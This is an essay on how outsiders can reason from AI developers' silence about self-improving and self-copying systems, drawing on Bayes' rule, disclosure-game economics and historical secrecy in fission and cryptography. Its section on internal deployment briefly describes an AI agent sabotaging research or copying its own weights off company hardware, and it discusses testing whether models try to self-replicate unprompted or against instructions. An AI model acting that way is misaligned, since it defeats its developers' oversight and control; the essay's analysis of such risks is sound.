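# Judging what AI companies have not published about self-improving and self-copying systems

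## What AI companies publish about self-improving and self-copying systems

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish only part of their research. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Little of what they publish concerns AI that improves AI, or AI that can copy itself from one computer to another, and outsiders disagree about what that implies. The idea of self-improving machines is much older than these companies. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Outsiders cannot fully judge whether anything like this has started, because only the companies' own staff can see some of the relevant work.

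### What the terms mean

A current AI system has two parts. One is the model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training determines. The other is the software around the model, which includes its starting instructions, the tools it can call, and the program that gives it files and runs its commands. People use "self-improvement" for changes to either part, and for two other things that don't change the system.

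Self-modifying systems are AI systems that change their own code, tools or trained parameters. For example, a coding agent might rewrite its own search tool, test the new version and keep it if it scores better. The agent's parameters stay the same, so the gain depends on how much more the same model can do with a better tool. An engineer can read the edit and undo it. Other systems update their own parameters by writing or selecting training examples, running a training job and continuing as the changed model. This is more expensive because it needs training hardware, and nobody can read the parameter changes the way they would read an edit to a program.

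AI research automation is the share of the work of developing AI that AI systems do themselves. It need not involve self-modification, since a model can debug the training code for its successor without changing itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any use of AI that speeds up AI research. The report came from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It separates engineering tasks (writing experiment code, fixing bugs, building datasets) from scientific ones (choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding how to allocate computing power), and it found the clearest benefits in engineering.

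Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. In its full form, no human directs the loop. A company can automate much of its research and still be far from that, because the work left to people limits the overall speedup. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the tasks run one after another, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of the work at ten times the speed, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's part were instantaneous, the project would go only five times faster, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old pace.

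Much of the disagreement about self-improvement concerns that remaining fifth. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected better models to take it over, which would remove the ceiling. Others expected some tasks to stay hard to automate, or researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. So a statement that AI writes most of a company's code is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of a loop. The same caution applies to announced goals. OpenAI has said it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but such a system could exist for some time while people still choose what it works on.

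A self-replicating system can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. This differs from self-improvement because the copy is no more capable than the original. The system has to obtain its own parameters, find a machine with enough memory and processing power, install the software and start it. The first step is trivial when anyone can download the model's parameters, but a model that exists only on its developer's servers would have to get its parameters past the company's security.

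A model may be able to copy itself but never try, or it may try and be blocked by a firewall, so its ability and its tendency also need separate tests. When researchers instruct a model to copy itself and it succeeds, they have measured its ability. Measuring its tendency takes a different experiment, one that tests whether it would try without being told to, or after being told not to.

### What is public and what is not

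AI companies have published some work on self-improving and self-copying systems. Google DeepMind has described AlphaEvolve, a system that finds better algorithms by rewriting and testing programs, and developers have reported tests of whether their models can copy themselves. Some results of these tests appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Developers also publish figures on how much their staff use AI. Toner and colleagues note that several developers have written safety frameworks that call for stricter precautions if a model can automate AI research.

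The published material is uneven, however, and the unevenness has a pattern.

| Subject | What developers tend to publish | What they rarely publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research systems | Selected successes | Failed projects and work in progress |
| AI use in their own research | Usage figures, staff surveys, anecdotes | How they divide spending and computing power between human-designed and AI-designed experiments |
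| Dangerous capabilities | Test results for models they are releasing | Test results for models they are keeping |
| Training | General descriptions, sometimes downloadable parameters | Methods, data, computing power and efficiency gains |

The last row is the best documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Six of the companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size or architecture, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The team's summary (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025) lists training data and training compute among the topics on which the whole industry is opaque.

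Efficiency gains are probably the most important omission for anyone trying to detect self-improvement. If AI systems were finding ways to train an equally good model with half the computing power, that reduction would be among the most direct signs of self-improvement, but publishing it would also help competitors. Toner and colleagues list such measurements among the indicators that are both valuable and feasible to collect, and note that some companies have begun to make them.

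### Why a company might not publish

The most common reasons for not publishing may well be mundane. Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next model, and much useful engineering consists of small improvements to known methods. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that draws on conversations with current and former employees of leading developers, suggests that reasons like these explain most unpublished safety work. The essay covers only safety research, and its author calls parts of it speculative. Lack of time is also a poor explanation for not publishing a major result, which would be worth the effort of writing up.

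Competition, by contrast, gives companies a stronger reason to withhold better results. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Anthropic's stated position in early 2024 was to publish all of its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Under that policy, a method by which AI speeds up AI research would stay private. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

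Concerns about security and hazard also grow with the importance of the result. Thieves cannot target a model they do not know about, and METR, a group that tests AI systems, concedes in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that secrecy provides some protection of this sort. Companies can also withhold a whole model, along with the papers about it, because it is hazardous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November story with more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported such fears among staff at both companies. Companies normally publish system cards when they release models, so a withheld model leaves a gap in the record even if nobody sets out to hide it.

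Legal and reputational worries are harder to observe. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. The essay also suggests that a company might hold back a safety technique until regulation tightens and rivals need one. New disclosure laws could make companies more guarded. The Georgetown workshop report warns that strict requirements could give company lawyers more say over what is released, and some participants who had worked in government praised the information developers shared informally.

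A developer may also publish nothing because its agents failed at research or because it never ran the experiment. Toner and colleagues point out that companies often lack a reason to spend resources on collecting this information, so some of the missing figures may not exist. They also note that a company that wants investment has an incentive to share whatever supports an exciting story. That incentive leads to announcements, but it does little to bring out the dull or unflattering numbers that would let an outsider check them.

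### From open to selective publication

For about a decade, large technology companies recruited academics with higher pay and, as Albergotti describes, a promise that they could keep publishing. Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* described the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models and most of their rivals. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI, at its founding in 2015, said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. In 2019, OpenAI took an early step away from openness by releasing a smaller, weaker version of its language model GPT-2 first and the full version later.

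After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the commercial race that followed made AI companies less willing to publish their research. Albergotti reported that by February 2024, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy." Daniel Zhang of Stanford was more measured, telling Albergotti that the big companies were publishing plenty of papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Zhang's description still seems about right.

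Google DeepMind had kept to the older tradition longer than most. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and begun requiring multiple approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The approvals are the more serious restriction, because the embargo only delays a paper, while a paper that isn't approved leaves no public trace.

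In the same months, companies published safety documents late or not at all. Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model as a public preview, and Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers the complaint that followed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports.

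Paper counts give weaker evidence of a similar trend. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. But the conferences grew tenfold over the decade, from 1,206 papers a year to 12,026, so a smaller share need not mean fewer papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures funding instead of authorship and also finds a peak followed by a decline. Industry funded under 2% of papers in 2015 and over 11% in 2020, after which the share fell by 14% in relative terms, to roughly 9.5%. Neither count isolates frontier developers or breaks papers down by topic.

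Coakley and colleagues found that the industry papers that do appear have become better documented, and that since 2018 they have compared well with academic papers in sharing code and describing experiments, among other things. The researchers suggest that this is due to selection, because companies may now send to conferences mainly work that resembles academic research, with code and data that no longer give them an edge. If so, someone who judged the industry by its published papers would think it was becoming more open.

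The transparency index is the newest broad measure of disclosure by AI companies. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 (Stanford HAI gives 40), but the two averages are not comparable because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators between editions and made several stricter. Participation rates are better evidence of a change in disclosure. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 30% in 2025. The decline was smaller among the nine companies scored in both years. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did in 2025. Because the index covers AI models in general, even a perfect score would provide little information about whether a developer had built a self-modifying system.

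Companies now disclose some information privately instead of publishing it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly provide for private disclosure. Governments may therefore be learning more about these companies while the public learns less.

### Why the strongest models are inside

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use that model. Some of it is unavoidable, because a model exists once training ends but is released only after testing and further work. With GPT-4, for example, OpenAI said that it took six months to study the model's risks and make it safer before the release. Staff can use a model in the meantime, and Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using new models for their work before the public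 gets them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer that the evaluation group Apollo Research published in April 2025, treats the period when a system is used only inside the company as a subject for governance in its own right. It argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, and that there appeared to be no rules for such use. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release suits products whose dangers fall on customers, but that an AI agent could sabotage research or copy its parameters off the company's hardware before it had any customers. Both self-improvement and self-replication could happen entirely during this internal period.

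A developer could also lengthen that period on purpose, because selling access to a model that speeds up research gives rivals the same help. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group, and participants also named pressures against keeping models internal: the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. A company could satisfy most of those pressures by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one internal. Outsiders could then test only the weaker version, which would mislead them about the company's capabilities.

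The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible. The workshop report describes one version in which AI research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few outward effects until the resulting systems start to operate in the world. A developer's best systems are at least as capable as its public models. The evidence has to help establish what the developer has beyond those models, how capable it is, and how long the disclosure lag would be, meaning the time between a model or result existing inside a company and the public learning of it.

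## How much a lack of publications should change an estimate

An outsider who looks for papers on a self-modifying system at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and finds none has learned something, but perhaps very little. A company with no such system would have nothing to publish, and a company that had one might keep quiet about it. How much the missing papers should change an estimate depends on how often companies in each position stay silent, and the revised estimate can be calculated from those frequencies using probability theory. Economists have studied the related question of why a company would stay silent when it knows its audience will draw conclusions from the silence.

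### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Let H be the claim that a company has a certain system, and S the observation that it has published nothing about it. Then

P(H | S) / P(not H | S) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)]

After a company is found to have published nothing about such a system, the odds that it has one equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of no publications if the company has the system, divided by the probability of no publications if it doesn't. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change.

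An outsider might start with a 10% estimate that a company has a self-modifying system able to do AI research, and assume that a company without one would always be silent. Out of 100 such companies, 10 would have the system. If companies with the system stay silent 90% of the time, 9 of those 10 are silent, along with the 90 without it. Nine of the 99 silent companies have the system, so the estimate falls only to 9.1%. If companies with the system stay silent just 30% of the time, 3 of the 93 silent companies have it, and the estimate falls to 3.2%.

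When a company that used to publish stops, the estimated chance that it has a self-improving or self-copying system can go up. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies have such a system, that 60% of those 10 would stop publishing, and that 20% of the other 90 would stop for other reasons. Stopping is then three times as likely for a company with the system. Six companies with the system and 18 without it stop, so the estimate for a company that stops rises from 10% to 6 in 24, or 25%. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reasoned this way in 1942, when he noticed that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals.

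Only the ratio matters in that calculation, and an ordinary explanation for the change brings it closer to 1. After late 2022, commercial competition led AI companies to publish less on many subjects. If 50% of companies without the system would have stopped publishing, compared with 60% of those with it, the estimate rises from 10% to only 11.8%. If a company stopped publishing on one topic but continued on all others, general competition would be much harder to accept as the explanation.

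The assumption that a company without the system always stays silent is also too strong. Developers sometimes report that a model failed a dangerous-capability test, because the result is reassuring. If half the companies without a self-replicating system would publish a failed test, and 90% of the companies with one would publish nothing, then silence is 1.8 times as likely from a company that has the system. Silence would then raise the 10% estimate to 16.7%.

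| What outsiders observe | Likelihood ratio | Estimate starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence, where a company with the system would be silent 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| Silence, where a company with the system would be silent 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| No report of a failed test, where half the companies without the system would publish one | 1.8 | 1.8% | 16.7% | 64.3% |
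| A halt in publishing that is three times as likely with the system | 3 | 2.9% | 25% | 75% |

The final estimate depends more on the starting estimate than on most of these observations. Two people who start at 1% and 50% will still disagree widely after learning that a company has published nothing on the subject.

Each further month of silence adds much evidence only if the company decides anew each month whether to publish. If a company that had the system made a new decision each month, with a 90% chance of staying silent each time, twelve silent months would lower a 10% estimate that it has the system to about 3%. But a company with a rule against publishing such work is silent every month for the same reason, so the whole year counts for hardly more than the first month, and the estimate stays near 9%.

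### When silence supports a conclusion

Historians call it an "argument from silence" when someone infers that something did not happen because a source fails to mention it. Logic textbooks list a close relative, the argument from ignorance, as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) dispute this in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, arguing that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones, and that some arguments with the same structure are good. Fifty careful trials that find no side effect are a decent reason to think a drug has none, but one careless trial is not.

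The philosopher Timothy McGrew analyzed the argument from silence in Bayesian terms in 2014. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) uses a Bayesian approach to assess one such argument by Walter Richard Cassels, a nineteenth-century critic of religion, and his opponents' replies. In Bayesian terms, an argument from silence is strong when the source would very probably have mentioned the event if it had happened. For that to be so, the writer must have known of the event and thought it worth recording, and the record must have survived and reached today's reader.

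Outsiders would know about an AI company's system only if staff had found out what it can do, managers had allowed publication, and outsiders could recognise the result. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 90%, each given that the step before it succeeded. The chance that outsiders would know is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that they would not know even if the system existed. Although none of the steps looks especially unlikely, a lack of publications would therefore lower a 10% estimate that the system exists to only 6.6%.

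A developer may not know that its model could copy itself, because nobody has given the model suitable tools and tried. The age of the work also matters, because Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes certain papers for six months. The absence of a paper is therefore almost no evidence about whether work covered by the embargo was finished last month, but it is stronger evidence that no such work was finished two years ago.

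The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. In one of his examples, failing to find intermediate fossils counts against common ancestry only to the extent that common ancestry made finding them more likely. In another, a net with wide holes brings up no small fish whether or not the lake is full of them, so catching none is no evidence about how many there are. A company's publication review can have the same effect. Under Anthropic's early-2024 policy on capabilities findings, for example, a method for automating AI research would be missing from its papers whether or not the company had one.

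If a company adopts a publication rule before anyone knows the results, a lack of publications is not evidence about what it found, because it will follow the rule whatever the results are. But if managers decide case by case, approving dull papers on AI research agents and blocking striking ones, which papers are missing depends on what the researchers found, and a careful observer can learn from the gap. Knowing a company's review policy therefore helps outsiders a good deal, even when they can't see anything it has blocked.

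The result also depends on which system the outsider has in mind. Suppose the outsider estimates a 20% chance that a company has only a modest self-modifying system, which it would publish 60% of the time, and a 2% chance that it has a powerful one, which it would publish 10% of the time. If the company publishes nothing, the estimate for the modest system falls to about 9%, while the estimate for the powerful system rises very slightly, to just over 2%. A lack of publications is stronger evidence against systems that a company would be happy to show than against systems it would want to protect, and the second group contains most of what people worry about.

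Silence should change an estimate more when it follows a direct question. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Madsen and Yousefi note that people commonly take a failure to deny an unflattering claim as a sign that it is true. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts make which others more probable, to work out when this inference is reasonable. They suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between what the source wants its audience to believe and outside constraints on what it can say. A company that would like to deny having a self-replicating system, but risks exposure if it lies, faces that conflict only when someone, such as a journalist, asks. Even then, if the company declines every question about unreleased models, its refusal to answer this one is little evidence that it has such a system.

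### Why silence should unravel

So far the outsider has supplied the probability of silence. Economists try to derive it from what the company wants, using models called disclosure games. In these models the company and its audience each anticipate what the other will do, and the simplest versions imply that hiding information doesn't work.

Suppose outsiders rate a company's research from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The company knows its score, can publish proof of it without expense or other drawbacks, and wants the highest rating it can get. If outsiders rated silent companies as average, at 50, every company above 50 would publish. The companies still silent would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would do better by publishing too. Once they did, the average among silent companies would drop to 12.5, and more of them would publish. This process, which economists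 call unraveling, ends only when outsiders assume that a silent company is at zero.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. He may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If he gives no number, the buyer should expect an empty box. The result doesn't depend on competition, so even a monopolist reveals everything.

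Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for what he calls a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. The buyer must draw a sensible conclusion from whatever he is told, and cannot resolve to ignore it. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, his actual report never leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full truth would. But a rational buyer's opinions must be correct on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data, and the buyer treats anything withheld with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

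If frontier developers were in this position, outsiders would hardly need inspections, because they could assume the worst about every missing result and usually be right. But Milgrom says this conclusion requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also works out a version in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. In one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither player gains by changing behaviour alone, the salesman always reports the most favourable observations that fit within the limit. The buyer then assumes that the omitted ones are no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning is useful for a launch announcement with five benchmark scores. Readers know that the company ran more tests, and they can reasonably guess that the other results were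 less impressive.

### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Unraveling stops if companies lose something by publishing. On the same 0-to-100 scale, suppose that a company loses *c* points by proving its score, perhaps because a competitor can use the information. Outsiders expect companies below some threshold *T* to stay silent, so the average silent company scores *T*/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, or *T* = 2*c*. If the loss is 10 points, companies below 20 stay silent. If it is 30, companies below 60 do, including some with better-than-average results. If it is 50 or more, no company publishes.

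The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published an early model of this kind in 1983. Zhu explains in a set of lecture slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, that the cost of disclosure introduces noise, because traders who see no disclosure can't tell whether the news was bad or was good but not worth the cost. Silence still lowers their opinion, but no longer to the minimum.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two of Verrecchia's findings. A higher fixed cost raises the threshold for publishing, as in the calculation above. More precise information lowers that threshold, because withholding a precise result does the firm more harm. The second finding fits what AI companies publish. Nobody yet has a precise measure of how much AI speeds up a company's own research, so a company loses little by withholding its rough estimate. If there were a standard, trusted measurement,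 withholding the result would do the company more harm.

Unraveling can also fail when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Part of Dye's answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has the information, so they can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news. Milgrom had mentioned this possibility in 1981 as a promising extension but did not explore it.

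Suppose, on the same 0-to-100 scale, that outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has run the relevant test. Companies that have run it will then publish scores above about 41 and hide the rest. Outsiders rate a silent company at 41, since only 29% of silent companies are hiding a score and the rest have none to report. If outsiders are 90% sure that the company ran the test, the threshold falls to 24, and about 68% of silent companies are hiding a score. Even at 99%, scores below 9 stay hidden. Companies will publish every score only if outsiders are certain that they ran the test.

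*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is good announces it. A seller who learns that it's bad says nothing, and buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. More generally, the paper finds that a sender in this situation always withholds some information, revealing everything in some cases and nothing in others. AI evaluations are often inconclusive too, for instance when a model fails a task and testers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or the right tools. The same problem arises when a company can choose not to announce an outside inspection, because the public can't distinguish an unfavourable inspection from one that never took place.

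### Which assumptions fit AI companies

Dye's assumption seems to fit frontier developers best, because outsiders rarely know which internal experiments a company has run or which figures it has collected. A law requiring a particular test would help even if it did not require publication, because outsiders would then know that a result existed and could ask why the company hadn't published it.

The assumption that companies can easily prove their claims fits the AI industry poorly. Grossman notes that a doctor can easily prove where he went to medical school but can't prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because nobody has defined "best." A developer can prove that a released model passes a test, since customers can repeat it. It is much harder for the developer to prove that it has no self-replicating system, or that its best internal model is no better than the public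 one. Outsiders can't tell a truthful denial from a false one, so a company with nothing to hide can't easily distinguish itself from the rest.

Verrecchia's fixed cost is closer to the truth but still too simple, because a better method is worth more to a rival. A company may therefore stay silent because its results are strong, which is the reverse of the usual reading. Suppose a company loses nothing by publishing a result that scores up to 60, but loses 60 points by publishing a higher one, because competitors would copy it. In one equilibrium, companies publish only the results between about 49 and 60, and hide both the weaker and the stronger ones. Readers would see only middling work and couldn't tell from it what the hidden results were. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so the assumptions don't settle what companies will do.

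All these models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A system that automates AI research would excite investors, alarm some regulators and show rivals what is possible. The meaning of a company's silence therefore depends on whose reaction matters most to it. If it mainly wants money and recruits, silence suggests that it has nothing impressive, but if it mainly worries about regulation, silence may mean that it has something alarming.

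The best reason to treat silence as evidence that a system doesn't exist is that companies have an incentive to boast to investors. A company can get most of the benefit by announcing a system without describing how it works, which gives competitors much less help. OpenAI has publicly set a date for building an automated AI researcher, so it would have an obvious reason to announce that it had met the goal. Silence about whether such a system exists is therefore stronger evidence against its existence than silence about its methods. If a company had built a commercially attractive research agent, the chance that it would stay silent may be closer to 30% than to 90%.

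Companies have much less reason to publicise self-replication than self-improvement. An AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers has little commercial appeal, and a company that built one might expect trouble from announcing it. The relevant omission is often a reassuring result. If a developer reported that its earlier models failed self-copying tests and then stops mentioning the subject, outsiders have a reason to raise their estimate, although a change in the company's testing programme would also explain the silence.

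Harbaugh and To (2005) find that announcing good news can make a sender look bad when the audience has some private information about the sender, because the worst sender with good news has the strongest incentive to disclose it. A sender whom the audience already rates highly may therefore keep quiet. By this logic, a small start-up with a self-improving coding agent has more to gain from publicity than a frontier developer with a similar one. Harbaugh and To also find that a highly rated sender can benefit when a third party reports the news, or when a rule forces everyone to report it. The effect is probably modest for companies that compete for billions of dollars, since investors and customers still want to hear about results.

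Staff may also leak what a company wants to keep secret. If there is a 90% chance of official silence and a 60% chance that staff keep the secret, the chance that outsiders hear nothing is 54%, and a 10% estimate that the system exists drops to 5.7%. Leaks make a system harder to hide, but they also increase the reward for hiding one successfully, because people who expect leaks will be reassured if there are none. This calculation assumes that a company's secrecy doesn't affect whether its staff talk. A project important enough to keep out of journals is likely to have fewer staff and stricter rules about talking, which makes it more likely that the company and its staff both stay silent.

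### How people read silence in an experiment

The models assume a rational audience, but real audiences may not reason so carefully. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game close to Grossman's and Milgrom's. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

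In this game, the theory predicts that a sender with a 5 should reveal it. Receivers should then expect silence to mean 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 should reveal it too, and so on down to 1. Revealing was free and receivers knew that the sender had a number, so neither Verrecchia's reason for silence nor Dye's applied, and a receiver who met silence should have guessed 1.

In practice, unraveling stopped partway. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. The researchers also asked players what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' guesses closely followed their stated beliefs, so they had misjudged what silence meant rather than just choosing numbers carelessly.

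This helps senders. If a sender expects silence to produce a guess of 2.5, she should hide a 1 or a 2 and reveal anything higher. The average hidden number is then 1.5, one point below the guess. Hiding a 2 is worthwhile only because the guess is lenient. If the receiver guessed 1 after every silence, the sender would do better to reveal the 2. Companies therefore have a reason to stay silent even when they have no trade secrets to protect and there is no doubt about what they know, because some of their audience won't notice the omission.

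Extreme skepticism was the correct response in the experiment because the laboratory removed the two obstacles that make silence ambiguous in real life. Both obstacles remain at a frontier developer, where publishing is expensive and outsiders don't know which tests took place, so the correct response is milder. Someone who treated every missing result as a concealed danger would often be wrong.

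Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked skepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback, and this part of the result probably does apply to people who follow AI companies. Repeated feedback would show receivers how low the hidden numbers tended to be, so they could adjust. People who follow AI companies seldom get that chance. They may never learn what a company withheld, or may learn it only years later, when they have usually stopped comparing the answer with what they assumed at the time. A missing result is also easier to overlook than a worrying one. An outsider can reduce that problem by listing the tests a company should be able to report before its system card appears, then checking which are absent.

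## Secret research in earlier fields and how it came to light

In a few older fields, secret research eventually came to light, so we can compare what outsiders suspected with what existed. In most of these cases, something other than an absence of published papers revealed the research.

### Nuclear fission

The physicist Leo Szilard began trying to keep research on nuclear chain reactions out of the journals before anyone had discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he proposed circulating results in this dangerous area only among physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found the idea alien. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard tried again in January 1939, after news of fission reached New York.

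By March 1939 Fermi and Szilard in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had both found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which might split other nuclei. Columbia delayed its papers and leading British physicists promised to cooperate, but Joliot's group had already published and would not stop. They doubted every laboratory would keep to an agreement to withhold results, and American press releases had led them to think the important facts were already out. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

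American physicists did adopt secrecy about a year later, while their country was still neutral. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around June. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, without government participation.

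Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet Union's newest expert on fission, noticed this gap in 1942. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that British and German papers had also been missing for two years, and he wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb.

He was right about the Anglo-Americans but only partly right about the Germans. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says that Germany essentially decided against building a bomb, and cites an estimate that its whole project involved about 1,000 people. German scientists had stopped publishing on anything remotely military when the war began, so they would have published nothing about fission whether or not Germany had a serious bomb programme. The gap in American publications was much better evidence of a bomb programme, because it began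 while the country was at peace.

Moscow also had better evidence than Flyorov's. By October 1941, a Soviet spy had passed on Britain's secret report on the feasibility of a bomb, about three months after it was finished. Holloway explains that Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first because German troops were approaching Moscow and the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence arrived about German work. The Wilson Center's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin. Flyorov's reasoning was good, but it probably mattered less than the spying.

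Szilard had once guessed correctly from a weaker clue, by luck. In January 1939 he learned of a telegram to a colleague that read "Joliot's experiments secret", and concluded that the French were working on fission. They were doing so by the time he wrote to them, but Weart points out that Joliot had not begun those experiments when the colleague left Paris, and nobody knows what the telegram referred to.

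### Two secrets in cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The recipient gives out one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a different one two months later. Ellis tells the story from memory in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ released in December 1997, a few days after he died.

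By then the public had been using the technique for years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea openly in 1976, and in April 1977 three researchers at MIT described the RSA method, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the general idea and three and a half on RSA. Williamson wrote up his simplest scheme, in which two people construct a shared key, in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same thing, although according to Ellis he had thought of it much earlier.

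GCHQ was behind on other points. Ellis concedes that his colleagues did not anticipate one major class of public-key methods, and Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that they never thought of digital signatures. He argues that they had the mathematics but did not see what it was for. Armies hand out keys through the chain of command, so they had little need for secure messages between strangers. The first military device to use public-key methods came only in the 1980s. An AI company could likewise have an important method for years without building much with it.

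No one could have detected GCHQ's work from an absence of papers, because nobody had ever published on public-key cryptography. Flyorov could notice a gap in fission research because physicists had been publishing on it until 1940.

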